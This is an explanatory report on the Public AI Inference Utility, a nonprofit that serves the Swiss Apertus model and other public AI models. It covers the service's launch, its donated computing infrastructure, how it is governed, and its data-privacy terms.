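# The Public AI Inference Utility

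## What the Utility is and how it was launched

The Public AI Inference Utility (the Utility) is a nonprofit service that lets anyone use AI language models built by public institutions. It offers a chat website much like ChatGPT and, for developers, an API, which lets their programs send requests to a model and receive answers. The Utility opened on 2 September 2025 as the way for people outside Switzerland to use Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions released the same day. Cloud companies and national supercomputing centres donated its initial computing power.

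### Inference, and who does it

Training a language model and running it are separate jobs with separate costs. In training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and then freeze them. In inference, someone sends the frozen model a request and a computer works out the reply. Schneider (2026), in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, calls inference a commodity because its cost rises and falls with use and starting out takes little capital. (Schneider helps lead Metagov, the research nonprofit behind the Utility, and has since founded an inference cooperative.) Usage is measured in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. A model reads a request as a string of tokens and writes its answer one token at a time, so a long conversation costs more than a short one. Every answer takes some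 computing time and money (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining inference cost*), and providers usually express that cost as a price per token.

Developers of open-weights models publish the models' parameters, or weights, so that others can download and run them. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up*, distinguishes this from full open source, where developers also release the training code and information about the training data. Apertus is fully open source.

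Neither kind of openness gives a member of the public anything to type into. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and at two bytes each, a common storage format, they fill about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. The release announcement, EPFL's *Apertus*, concedes the point: professionals will find the model simple to set up, but practical use also takes servers, cloud infrastructure or a user interface. (EPFL is the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne and one of the model's makers.)

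The Utility set out to fill this gap. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), public labs can build good models but often lack the means to serve them reliably, and national supercomputing centres are not set up to answer the public around the clock. This is the Utility's own account of why it should exist, so it should be read with some caution, but it is plausible because supercomputing centres mostly serve researchers. The Swiss centre was able to run inference, but serving everybody was not its job. When it started its own inference service, alongside the updated model described in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* in July 2026, it opened the service to its existing users and to Swiss academics.

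### The case for public AI

Joshua Tan, who leads the Utility, argued for something like it two years before the launch in *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), a short paper on which he was the fourth author. The paper defines public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provision and govern. It describes several forms this could take: a "public option" that competes with commercial chatbots, a national agency, or library-like organisations that give people access to many models and help in using them. The Utility most resembles the library-like organisations.

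Vincent and colleagues mainly argue that a government that builds and runs AI learns things it cannot learn by regulating someone else's, and will therefore regulate better. They add that governments are practised at choosing suppliers and at getting many organisations to work on one project, as with the human genome. Citizens can also use a public service and see what it does, while mostly specialists draft industry rules. But a public body that offers a service takes on costs and possibly legal liability, and people will ignore the service unless it is good, or at least competitive with private ones. Vincent and colleagues think even a neglected service might teach a government something. That is true, but it would not help much in running a utility.

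According to the paper, the same model with the same weights can be public, private or open-source, a point that bears directly on what the Utility does. Whether a model is public depends partly on who runs it and on what terms, and publishing the weights does not determine either.

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for public AI, turned the idea into a white paper first released for an event at the Library of Congress. The coalition argues that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it, and that a few large firms are on course to own infrastructure that everyone will depend on. It defines public AI by three features. Public access means that essential tools are available to all, free or at cost. Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control over how those tools develop. "Permanent public goods" means that funding and ownership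 are set up to sustain the results and stop private firms from enclosing them.

The Utility met the first of these conditions on its opening day because the chat was free. The other two are harder to meet for a service that a private nonprofit runs on donated machines. The Utility also doesn't fit neatly within the 2023 definition, read strictly. Public institutions made and funded Apertus, but no public body governs the website that serves it, and Amazon owns some of the computers. Vincent and colleagues do allow for public bodies running their infrastructure with private and nonprofit partners, an arrangement roughly like the Utility's.

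### Who is who

The Utility's team publishes under the name "Public AI". The Public AI Network is a different body, which Public AI's *About us* describes as a "sister project". The Network advocates for public AI, while the Utility runs a service, though its team also does advocacy. Metagov, a nonprofit research lab that studies how people govern themselves online, is the Utility's fiscal sponsor, meaning that the Utility operates under Metagov's legal status as a nonprofit. Metagov began as a collaboration between Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab and became independent in January 2020.

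Tan, Metagov's cofounder and research director, is the Utility's lead maintainer, a title from open-source software for the person who looks after a project and its code. The technical lead is Joseph Low, a research engineer whom Public AI introduced in its September 2025 newsletter. Low has a background in computer science and human-computer interaction and wrote a master's thesis on the commodification of community. In a quotation on the team's website, one colleague compares the operation to "three toddlers in a trench coat", and it does feel like a small start-up.

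### Apertus

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) developed Apertus (Latin for "open"). It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the smaller one suits individual use. EPFL reports that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, though other accounts say 1,500 or 1,800, and that 40% of the data was in languages other than English. The developers used only publicly available data and removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI training, even from older collections. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report an estimate by Imanol Schlag, the project's technical lead, that the final training run took 6 million GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) and the whole effort perhaps 10 million. They estimate that this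 would cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial rates. Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, when the best commercial models scored above 92%. Sanders and Schneier compare it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT of 2022.

### The launch

Public AI's launch press release, *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025), described the Utility as an infrastructure layer that would bring Apertus to users worldwide, "especially in under-resourced and non-commercial settings". To do this, it would coordinate computing power donated by partners such as Amazon Web Services, AI Singapore and CSCS. According to the release, the collaboration was also meant to establish new frameworks for governing and buying public AI, and to show that open models backed by public institutions could be a viable alternative to "corporate monopolies".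 Tan presented the launch as an example of public institutions leading instead of waiting for the private sector to set the terms.

That day, people could use only a chat site with two models, Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION v4. The word "public" fits SEA-LION loosely. Recent SEA-LION models, as Sanders and Schneier note, are largely adaptations of commercial open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, neither of which discloses its training data.

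Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) calls the organization the "official international deployer" of Apertus. The description is Public AI's own, but the Swiss institutions did name the Utility in their announcement as the route to Apertus for people outside Switzerland. Inside the country, the partner was Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecoms company, which offered the model to its business customers and to participants in a series of hackathons. This left out private individuals who only wanted to try the model. Public AI invited the "just curious" to use its site wherever they were, so in practice the Utility was also the obvious way for much of the Swiss public to access Apertus.

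Two weeks later the Utility also became available through Hugging Face, the platform where most developers of open models publish their work. Hugging Face lets users run many of those models on the servers of outside companies, which it calls inference providers. On 17 September Hugging Face (2025) announced that it had added the Utility to the list. Developers who already used Hugging Face's software could name "publicai" as the provider in a few lines of code, log in with their existing Hugging Face account and get answers from Apertus, without registering with the Utility. Hugging Face added no markup to the provider's price, and at the time the Utility charged nothing.

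In its newsletter, Public AI called itself the only public inference provider on the platform and said it was working hard to keep the service free "or at least extremely cheap" for developers. By February 2026, Sanders and Schneier described the price for developers as nominal, while the chat remained free.

### Press coverage

The same newsletter lists "global media coverage" among the first week's achievements. The coverage was extensive, but nearly all of it was about Apertus.

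Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*, from the international arm of the Swiss public broadcaster, is well reported and includes comments from Hugging Face's head of research and Swiss industry groups. It compares Apertus with Meta's Llama 3 of 2024 and explains that researchers and companies can download it, but mentions neither the Utility nor Tan. Engadget's *Switzerland launches its own open-source AI model* quotes Tan on AI as public infrastructure "like highways, water, or electricity", but introduces Tan only as a leading proponent of that idea. The Swiss institutions' announcement, which contains the same quotation, gives Tan's title at the Utility. Engadget's article also says that readers can get Apertus from Swisscom or Hugging Face, but doesn't mention that there is a free chat site.

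Three trade outlets covered the Utility slightly better, though none looked into the service itself. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces a open language model* weighs the model's strengths (translation into Romansh) against its weaknesses (reasoning, general knowledge) and mentions in its last line that readers can test it on "PublicAI". BetaNews' *New fully open and transparent large language model launches* and IDM's *Swiss Open Source AI Targets Compliance* both name the Utility, but they repeat the wording of the Swiss announcement.

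Users and some experts soon complained that Apertus answered badly. In an interview summarised in Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model*, Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, said that several sites had turned Apertus into a chatbot and so led people to expect a Swiss ChatGPT, when its makers meant it as raw material for researchers, companies and administrations to adapt. He named no site, but the Utility's fitted the description. The criticism is awkward for the Utility because a chat window was what it offered the general public, and that invites comparison with ChatGPT, where Apertus was least likely to do well.

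The fullest outside account appeared in February 2026 on the website of Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security. He and Nathan Sanders had interviewed Tan and Schlag the previous November. Most of the article concerns Apertus. One paragraph covers the Utility's donors, funders and possible future income. The article also mentions a separate cooperative with a confusingly similar name, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, founded to partner with the makers of Apertus. Sanders and Schneier are not neutral, since they count themselves among the first to argue for public AI, and the Public AI Network's white paper credits them with coining the phrase. They fault the Apertus project for keeping its distance from democratic oversight and are frank about its test scores, but they do not give the Utility comparable scrutiny.

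An opinion piece in the Taipei Times, written soon after the launch, is a different kind of source, because Tan co-wrote it. Tan and Jacob Taylor of the Brookings Institution present the pooling of computers behind Apertus as a model for international cooperation. They urge middle-sized powers to scale up initiatives like the Utility and to build an "Airbus for AI", a shared laboratory that would train open models for everyone. The author note identifies Tan as Metagov's cofounder and research director and Taylor as a 2025 Public AI Fellow, but does not mention that Tan runs the Utility.

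Swissinfo covered Apertus again on the first anniversary of the launch. Ibrahim reported four million downloads from Hugging Face, spoke to companies that had used the model or decided against it, and quoted the project's community lead, who knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The article does not mention the Utility.

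## How a request is served on donated computers

The Utility runs other institutions' models on other organisations' computers. It adds the software that takes in a request, checks it, finds a machine to answer it and sends back the reply. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes how the team built the first version for the launch with help from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* (June 2026) sets out a more developed design. Its authors include Jourdan, who works for AWS, Bailón Humpert, who works for Intel, and Tan, so nearly every performance figure below comes from the Utility or one of its suppliers.

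### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone uses the chat site to ask Apertus a question about tax. The site is an adapted copy of Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface that works with many models. The visitor logs in through Cognito, an Amazon service that manages accounts. Cognito didn't log people out in the standard way Open WebUI expected, so Low looked into writing a small program to fake the missing step.

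Developers sign up on a separate platform, create an API key (a secret string that identifies the account) and include it in every request their programs send. In the early design, these requests went to Zuplo, a commercial gateway that checks keys before passing traffic on. According to Public AI's *Getting Started*, a program also had to identify itself by name, to deter spam bots, and could send at most 20 requests a minute during Swiss AI Weeks, a series of events around the launch.

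The request then went to the router, LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that organisations can run on their own machines. LiteLLM held each user to a rate limit and a budget so that a few heavy users could not crowd out everyone else. The team had to adjust the budgets to avoid locking people out too soon. LiteLLM also applied the safety filter, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which screened for personal information, abuse and prompt injection (text written to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). According to Public AI, the filter added about 5–8% to the response time.

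The request then reaches a server running vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model into memory and generates the answer. Much of vLLM's value comes from sharing a machine among many people. To produce a single token, the chips have to read all the model's parameters from memory, which is 140 gigabytes for the larger Apertus model. Through batching, they can use one read to generate the next token in many conversations at once. vLLM also keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

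The servers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a developer with a program written for OpenAI's models can try Apertus by changing little more than the address, the key and the model's name.

Several partners ran copies of the same model, so the Utility also needed a load balancer, software that spreads requests over the available machines. Public AI promised at the launch that this would work regardless of which country's computers handled a request. Public AI's *Become a Model Partner* also lists failover among the Utility's services, meaning that requests go elsewhere when a machine stops responding. The engineers could also choose where to send traffic. A few weeks after the launch, the makers of Apertus wanted to demonstrate it live at an AWS event in Zurich, and that week the team moved most of the traffic to AWS's machines in the city. Much of it had previously gone to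 partners in Austria and Germany. Users whose conversations ran on the Zurich machines saw the line "Served from Zurich on AWS infrastructure".

The June 2026 design follows the same sequence, with an Amazon service at almost every step. CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network, sits in front of the chat site, and Amazon's web firewall protects both the site and the developers' gateway. The team had earlier considered Cloudflare, a competitor, for this job. Cognito still handles logins, and Bedrock Guardrails still handles filtering. The vLLM servers run on Amazon's container system, which starts more copies when demand rises and stops them when it falls. Amazon's databases and file stores hold data that must be kept after a request ends. Jourdan and colleagues mention only "a gateway layer" where the early design had LiteLLM, so it is unclear whether the Utility still uses LiteLLM.

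### What the chat site adds to a question

The chat site starts each conversation it sends to Apertus with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about how to answer. At launch there was one prompt for Switzerland and one for Singapore, and Public AI invited each community to decide what its prompt should contain.

Logged-in users could also type "#" to call up a national knowledge base for Switzerland or Singapore. Public AI labelled this feature experimental. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Web search does much the same with pages from the internet. There was also a Swiss German plugin, "Schwiizerdütsch", which Public AI said its German-speaking users loved.

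These additions suit Apertus, whose general knowledge reviewers had found weak, because a model with limited knowledge can still answer well when given the right page. They also make the chat site an imperfect way to judge the model itself, since the search may greatly improve an answer and the system prompt may make it worse.

The site limited Apertus to a context window of 65,536 tokens, or roughly 50,000 English words, which was the most text the model could take into account at once. The site also capped each answer at 8,192 tokens.

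### Who gave the computers

For September 2025, Public AI reported an allocation of over 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries. This equals about 160 GPUs running continuously all month, or eight per cluster, the usual number in one large server (20 × 8 × 720 hours = 115,200). The figure therefore seems to count the capacity on offer, and it doesn't measure how much of that capacity users needed.

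Public AI called this a "Geneva-sized amount of inference", about what a city of that size spends on consumer computing in a month, but did not show its calculation. A month's donated capacity was about 2% of the roughly 6 million GPU-hours used in the final training run of Apertus, ignoring differences between the chips.

The partners gave very different things, and some of the donations are much better documented than others.

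| Partner | What it is | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon's cloud business | 24 GPUs in Zurich, on credits worth about $124,000 over three months; engineers' time |
| Exoscale | European cloud company | Capacity in Austria |
| Jülich | German supercomputing centre | Capacity in Germany |
| CUDO Compute | Commercial cloud company | One server with eight GPUs, in Norway |
| CSCS | Swiss national supercomputing centre | Computing power, amount not stated |
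| AI Singapore | Singapore's national AI programme, maker of SEA-LION | Computing power, amount not stated |
| NCI Australia | Australian national research computing centre | Computing power, amount not stated |
| Intel | Chipmaker | Support for processor-based servers at AWS, from about the end of November 2025; engineers' time |

The known GPUs in Zurich and Norway total 32, a fifth of the 160. The rest must have come from the other partners or from additional AWS machines, but the published accounts don't give a breakdown.

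CUDO Compute's *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* describes the Norwegian server, which had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with a total of 752 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold five copies of the larger Apertus. vLLM split one copy of the model across all eight GPUs, and NGINX, a common open-source web server, handled the encrypted connections. The whole system was running within hours. The Public AI team, quoted on CUDO's page, describes the set-up as "literally just 'docker compose up'", a single command that starts a prepared set of programs. CUDO reports more than 20,000 users and 1,000 simultaneous sessions, but other partners were answering requests at the same time, so the 20,000 users are probably those of the whole service.

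### Sizing the Zurich cluster

To work out how many machines to request from AWS, the team estimated how many people might use Apertus at the same time. Its benchmark was the launch of Meta's Llama 3, which Public AI says peaked at about 5,000 simultaneous users. The team thought half of that, 2,500, was realistic for Apertus. The benchmark is shaky because Public AI gives no source for it, and 5,000 is surprisingly low for the launch as a whole, given that Meta built Llama 3 into an assistant on WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. It may still have been good enough as a rough guess at demand for a new open model.

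The target led to three "pods" in Zurich, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. A single A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and the larger Apertus model takes up 140, so each pod split that model across its eight GPUs. A copy of the 8B model ran alongside it. The remaining memory held the KV cache, which grows with every conversation in progress and so limits how many people a pod can serve at once.

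At full load each pod would have had about 830 users, or a little over 100 per GPU. That load is plausible because most people in a chat are reading or typing at any given moment, and batching lets a GPU work on many of the remaining conversations together. CUDO's 1,000 sessions on eight newer GPUs come to a similar 125 each. Neither figure comes with a speed in tokens per second, so it's hard to know how long people had to wait at the busiest times. The 2,500 figure was a planning target, and the Zurich pods may never have carried that many users.

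The credits came to about $124,000 for three months, which is about $41,000 a month, or $17 a month for each simultaneous user in the plan. If all 24 GPUs had run continuously for 90 days, they would have supplied 51,840 GPU-hours (24 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days), at roughly $2.40 each. At that rate, the September allocation from all the partners would have been worth around $275,000, though the CUDO server's newer chips would probably have cost more.

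The credits lasted far longer than the team had projected. Public AI attributes this to efficient batching, traffic control and the later use of Intel processors for part of the work. So $2.40 is a planning price, and the actual cost of answering requests may have been quite different. Credits are also a discount on Amazon's own prices, and presumably cost Amazon less than their face value.

Public AI reports that batching kept the GPUs about 70–80% utilised without a queue building up. This is high for a public service, because traffic rises and falls through the day, and the figure may cover only busy periods. If it held around the clock, the Utility wasted very little of its donated computing capacity.

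### Moving the smaller models to Intel processors

The Zurich plan ran to the end of November 2025. Around then the Utility began adding servers without GPUs in the same AWS region. These ran models on Intel's Xeon processors, which are general-purpose server chips. Bailón Humpert led this work on Intel's side.

A general-purpose processor can run a language model, but it reads memory much more slowly than a GPU, and reading the parameters usually limits the speed. The 8B version of Apertus takes up about 16 gigabytes, roughly a ninth as much as the 70B version, so the processor has far less to read for each token. An ordinary server can therefore produce text at a tolerable pace for a chat, and the Utility can save its scarce GPUs for the large model. In the June 2026 design, Apertus 8B runs on R8i, an Intel-based type of AWS server, while the 70B version stays on GPUs.

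Jourdan and colleagues call the Intel servers cost-effective for models of this size because R8i machines run AI models up to 40% faster than the previous Intel generation. They don't compare the servers with GPUs, which is the comparison that matters to the Utility. A busy GPU can spread its cost over many users through batching, so the Intel servers probably make most sense for models that only a few people use at a time, as is the case for many national models.

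The other advantage is that the set-up is easy to copy. AWS offers Xeon servers in its regions worldwide, in smaller sites near large cities, and as equipment it installs on a customer's premises, so the Utility can reuse the design for an institute that needs its model to run inside a particular country. The Intel servers have hosted the 8B Apertus, the European model EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models, among others.

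### From two models to eleven

The chat site opened with Apertus and SEA-LION. By March 2026 the Utility was also serving Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Hugging Face's *PublicAI* used the 32-billion-parameter version in its sample code. In July, Public AI's *Available Models* listed 11 entries for developers, including six versions of Apertus and two of SEA-LION. The other three were a smaller Olmo (7 billion parameters), the Polish model Bielik (11 billion), and EuroLLM (22 billion), which the list credits to the European Union.

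The developers' catalogue contained five families of models. The Spanish ALIA models, which Public AI had named in June among those running on the Intel servers, were missing from the July list, as was the larger Olmo. The new entries also stretch the idea of a public model, since the Allen Institute, which develops Olmo, is a private body. But it publishes its training code and data along with the weights, which makes Olmo more open than SEA-LION.

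The biggest change that summer was Apertus 1.5, which the Utility offered from the day of its release, 24 July 2026. The Swiss team had continued training the original models, adding 4 trillion tokens for the 8B version and 2 trillion for the 70B. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the new version accepts images, follows instructions more reliably and makes better use of outside tools such as web search. It also has experimental support for speech. In an optional thinking mode, the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Visitors could try the 8B version in this mode without logging in.

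Two of the improvements increase the computing resources the Utility needs. A model in thinking mode writes many tokens before it answers. The context window also grew fourfold, to 262,144 tokens. A conversation that fills it needs about four times as much KV cache as one that filled the old window, which leaves less memory on the machine for other users.

### Outside the orbit of big tech?

The Utility's reliance on Amazon makes it hard to accept its promise to show that public AI can work "outside the orbit of big tech", which it made in *Become an Inference Partner*, Public AI's appeal for donors of computing power. Public AI says the Utility got started through the Swiss team's introduction to AWS. AWS staff taught the team how to host a model, gave it sample configurations that it used almost verbatim, and spent late nights watching the traffic after the launch. By June 2026 Amazon supplied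 the firewall, the logins, the safety filter, the database and the servers for both sizes of Apertus. The move to Intel processors reduced the need for GPUs, but the Intel machines are also Amazon's.

The Utility can reasonably reply that it is able to leave a partner. vLLM and Open WebUI are open source, the model weights are public, and it has several partners. CUDO's server ran the larger Apertus on a few open-source programs, which CUDO Compute presents as proof that a national model can run without the largest cloud providers. Exoscale is another alternative, and its model-hosting service runs only in European and Swiss data centres, according to A1 Digital's *Sovereign AI*. The best evidence is probably the week of the Zurich demonstration, when the team moved most of its traffic from one set of partners to another and could presumably have moved it back.

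This reply works for the machines that run the models, but less well for the services around them. Bedrock Guardrails and Cognito are Amazon's own products, and to replace them the Utility would have to choose, connect and test substitutes with what Jourdan and colleagues call "lean engineering resources". The database would be easier to replace because it is compatible with PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system. Jourdan and colleagues also credit the AWS design with keeping requests and user data within Swiss jurisdiction, but that cannot have been true of the whole service in its first months, when partners in Austria, Germany and Norway answered some requests.

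A public host would fit the Utility's aims better than Amazon. CSCS is the obvious candidate, but it deducts use of its own inference service from the computing time it has granted to research projects, and this system makes no provision for members of the public.

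## Who decides, and what happens to users' data

The Utility launched with a promise of "public governance". Public AI said that its funding, model selection and operating principles were "fully open", and that each country's users could decide as a community what their system prompt should be. Outsiders can see much of how the Utility works, but it is much harder to find a way for them to make decisions about it.

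### What Metagov may do

Anyone who uses the Utility enters into a contract with Metagov. The undated *Terms and Privacy* on Public AI's website in June 2026 let Metagov change, suspend or close the service without liability, and close any account "for any reason at any time". If Metagov closes an account, the user also loses the chats in it. This clause is headed "Enforcement and Appeals" but contains no way to appeal. Metagov guarantees no level of availability, and it caps its liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Massachusetts law applies, and a user in Zurich would have to pursue a complaint in Massachusetts.

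Metagov adapted the text from the published policies of Basecamp, a software company. Commercial services commonly reserve similar powers, and Metagov openly tells users that "you need to place a lot of trust in us". The same clauses were in the version of 12 September 2025, ten days after the launch. Nick Vincent, lead author of *An Alternative to Regulation*, reproduces that version on his website as *Terms and Privacy*, a chapter of *Data Flywheels and Public AI*, which is a draft "mini-book" about collecting data for public AI.

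Both versions also require users to be at least 18, limit the service to research and education, and prohibit uses including political campaigning, lobbying and "intentionally sowing division". The last prohibition is vague, so a lot depends on who applies it, and Metagov does so alone. Public AI compares its service to a water supply and a public library, which usually have to give a reason before they cut someone off. That comparison makes Metagov's sole control more notable than it would be for a commercial chatbot.

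### Choosing models and writing prompts

Public AI has published criteria for choosing models in *Become a Model Partner*. In the December 2025 version, it gives priority to models with a clear national or scientific identity, launches with a "news hook" such as a national event or AI strategy, and developers endorsed or sponsored by public institutions. It also strongly encourages developers to help recruit donors of computing power. Interested institutions write to Tan.

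These criteria suit a small organisation that wants to show governments there is demand for public models, since a news hook brings visitors and official backing adds legitimacy. But none of them concerns a model's accuracy or safety, or how much its developer discloses about the training data. Public AI called its first models "vetted" without explaining the vetting. It also doesn't say who makes the final choice, or whether a rejected developer can find out why.

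There is even less information about the system prompts. The invitation to decide "as a community" came without a definition of the community, a place to vote or a rule for settling disagreements. Public AI's *About us* names Metagov and the Utility's funders but no board. As a US nonprofit corporation, Metagov must have directors, but the terms give users no part in choosing them. In December 2025, Public AI's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, described it as "a union of independent projects and contributors" and invited people to report problems or bring new projects. The September 2025 newsletter offered a volunteer form, a question-and-answer session and a forthcoming "Plus" mode for contributors only. None of these pages describes a vote or any other procedure for users or governments to make decisions.

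Outsiders have some influence because anyone can propose a change to the published code, though in open-source projects the maintainers normally decide whether to accept it. People who disagree with the maintainers' decisions can copy the code and run their own version if they have access to enough computers.

The openness also has limits. On 10 November 2025 a group of mostly Swiss volunteers held a call with Tan and Low. The group's notes, Swiss Inference Utility's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), record that the team had an internal dashboard of usage figures that it couldn't yet share, though it was willing to post a weekly screenshot. Tan thought the results of a user survey should be public but said the team had no time to release them. Tan also acknowledged that there was too little documentation and that Zuplo and some other cloud services were not open source, although Public AI had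 written at the launch that "everything is open source". Haste probably explains much of this, because the Swiss AI team had approached the Utility only a month and a half before Apertus was released.

The volunteers also discussed founding an association, and their group became the Swiss Public Inference Utility, the separate organisation that Sanders and Schneier mention. In *From data collective to public AI cooperative*, loleg writes that its original purpose was to support Public AI's work locally and to experiment with collecting user data from the Utility. In a later post, the organisation announced a cooperative to sustain the mission of Apertus in Switzerland. The Swiss group is the closest thing to an organised national community around the Utility. It could be a sensible body to write the Swiss prompt, but neither post gives it that power.

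### What the Utility keeps

According to Public AI's June 2026 terms, Metagov stores each user's email address, username and settings, every prompt and answer, and any files, images or audio the user uploads. It may also log IP addresses, browser details, time zones and the features people use. Mixpanel, an outside company, supplies the analytics.

Metagov deletes technical logs within 90 days. When a user deletes a chat, Metagov removes it from active systems within 30 days but keeps backups for 90. A deleted chat could therefore remain in a backup for about four months, or longer if a legal case requires it. The terms set no time limit for chats that users don't delete. Users can export all their chats or delete them from the settings menu.

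Metagov encrypts data as it travels between the user and the site but not in storage, because it was waiting for Open WebUI to support that. It has had no formal security audit, and it asks people not to use the service for sensitive data.

Metagov may also share aggregate statistics, such as total usage and the proportion of questions on a given topic, with universities, open-source developers and like-minded nonprofits. These statistics exclude the content of chats and any figure based on fewer than 100 users.

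### From a private chat to public data

The data flywheel lets users publish chats they choose. Users of a public model notice where it does well and where it fails, and its developers can learn from those conversations. *The OpenWebUI Action MVP*, another chapter of the mini-book, describes how the flywheel works.

The user first turns on sharing in the chat site's settings and chooses a licence. With CC0, the user gives up all rights. CC BY requires credit, and CC BY-SA also requires people who adapt the material to share it on the same terms. The user then chooses a machine-readable statement about AI use. The default is a request that developers not train generative models on the chat unless they give credit. Finally, the user picks a name to publish under, which can be a username, a pseudonym or "anonymous".

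To share a conversation, the user clicks the flywheel button. The site shows what it will publish and under which settings, and the user can add comments before confirming. The software then combines the messages, the user's choices and some details about the model into one record, which it submits to a dataset on Hugging Face as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect and discuss. Automated checks look for email addresses, phone numbers, government identifiers and payment details. Reviewers can ask for edits, reject the chat or move it to a private quarantine. If they accept the chat, it joins the public dataset.

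The pull request can make a chat public before any human has reviewed it. The first design, described in the September 2025 version of *The OpenWebUI Action MVP*, kept chats in a private "waiting room" until a daily script had checked them. The team abandoned this because contributors couldn't see their contribution, link to it or follow its progress. That complaint is reasonable, but the waiting room was safer for contributors who hadn't noticed a phone number in their chat.

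The pseudonym also protects people less than they might expect. The software derives it from the user's account ID by a fixed rule, so readers can link everything a person publishes under it. In the first design, contributor codes included a "salt", an extra string that makes such codes harder for outsiders to reproduce. The later pseudonyms have no salt, so anyone who learned an account's ID could probably work out the matching pseudonym. *Public AI Data Flywheel*, the guide for users, recommends "anonymous" to people who want to avoid this.

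Contributors can ask the team to remove a chat from its own copy of the dataset, but the team can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded under an open licence or enforce a request not to train on a chat. On the November 2025 call, Low said the flywheel was a demo, not ready for production, and that students were working to finish it.

### "Privacy-first"

At launch, Public AI called the service "privacy-first" and promised that by default it would not share users' prompts and answers or use them for training. But the June 2026 terms allow Metagov to give vetted academic researchers raw copies of the database, which may include usernames, email addresses and whole conversations. This applies to everyone who hasn't deleted their chats or written to the support address to opt out.

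The researchers must sign an agreement that limits them to non-commercial projects on how people use language models, AI safety or AI ethics, forbids them to contact or profile users, and requires them to delete the raw data when the project ends. They may publish only aggregate findings, with each figure based on at least 10 users. These safeguards depend on researchers following the agreement, since a raw copy would let them see who wrote what. The clause also contradicts Public AI's promises in the same document not to share account information with third parties without explicit permission, and to share individual chats only if their owner joins the flywheel.

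Other documents describe researcher access differently. The October 2025 version of the flywheel guide, *Public AI Data Flywheel*, says users must opt in to it. By May 2026, the guide's launch plans no longer included researcher access.

| Version | Document | Researcher access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | *Terms and Privacy*, on Vincent's website | Opt-in; no account identifiers; deletion within 180 days |
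| October 2025 | *Public AI Data Flywheel* | Opt-in; no account IDs |
| May 2026 | *Public AI Data Flywheel* | "Not part of the initial launch" |
| June 2026 (undated text) | Terms on the site of Public AI | Opt-out; raw copies may include usernames and emails |

*The Life of a Chat*, also from the mini-book, adds that account data is "never available to outside partners". Its sample account record contains a scrambled version of the email address instead of the address itself. This seems inconsistent with a database copy that includes email addresses.

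It is unclear which text is the newest. The terms on the Utility's site may be an old draft. They describe the flywheel's private staging area, while the version of 12 September 2025 already mentions pull requests. They also list only the Swiss AI Initiative and AI Singapore as model providers, although the Utility was serving Olmo by March 2026. Or someone may have added the researcher clause later and left the rest alone. Metagov promises to update the date at the top of the page after each significant change, but the page has no date.

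The mistake, if it is one, matters because the terms on the site are the ones users accept. A careful user would assume that the opt-out clause applies. None of these documents mentions a researcher who has received a copy. But on the November 2025 call, the team suggested that a volunteer with a concrete plan could sign a legal agreement to work with the production database, which is otherwise closed.

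Metagov also can't guarantee on its own that the promise about training will be kept. The Utility sends some prompts straight to a model developer's computers, and the developer decides whether to keep them or use them to improve its service. Metagov has no data agreements with these developers and leaves users to exercise their privacy rights with each one separately.

### Swiss data and European law

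In June 2026, Jourdan and colleagues claimed that the AWS system kept user data "within Swiss jurisdiction". One difficulty with this claim is the use of partners in other countries. Another is that the terms online that month listed "localized data storage outside the US" among the things Metagov does not offer.

Both statements could be true if the main database was in Zurich but Metagov was unwilling to promise it would stay there. Even then, "jurisdiction" would be too strong a word, because Metagov and Amazon are both American, and US law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

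The promise on European privacy law is harder to defend. In December 2025 Public AI told prospective model partners that the Utility would handle "compliance with relevant laws such as GDPR", the EU's data protection regulation. But the June 2026 terms, like those of September 2025, advise anyone who needs formal GDPR documents not to use the service. Metagov offers no data processing agreements, the contracts that GDPR requires when one organisation handles personal data on another's behalf. It also doesn't offer the EU's standard clauses for sending data abroad, and it has no representative in the EU or the UK.

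Some of this is only paperwork that a casual user will never need, but the representative matters more because GDPR generally requires a foreign organisation to appoint one if it regularly offers services to people in the EU. Metagov commits to deleting data on request within 30 days, providing export tools and never selling personal data. These commitments serve some of GDPR's purposes, but a ministry that gave the Utility its model, relying on the December promise, would still have good reason to consult its lawyers.

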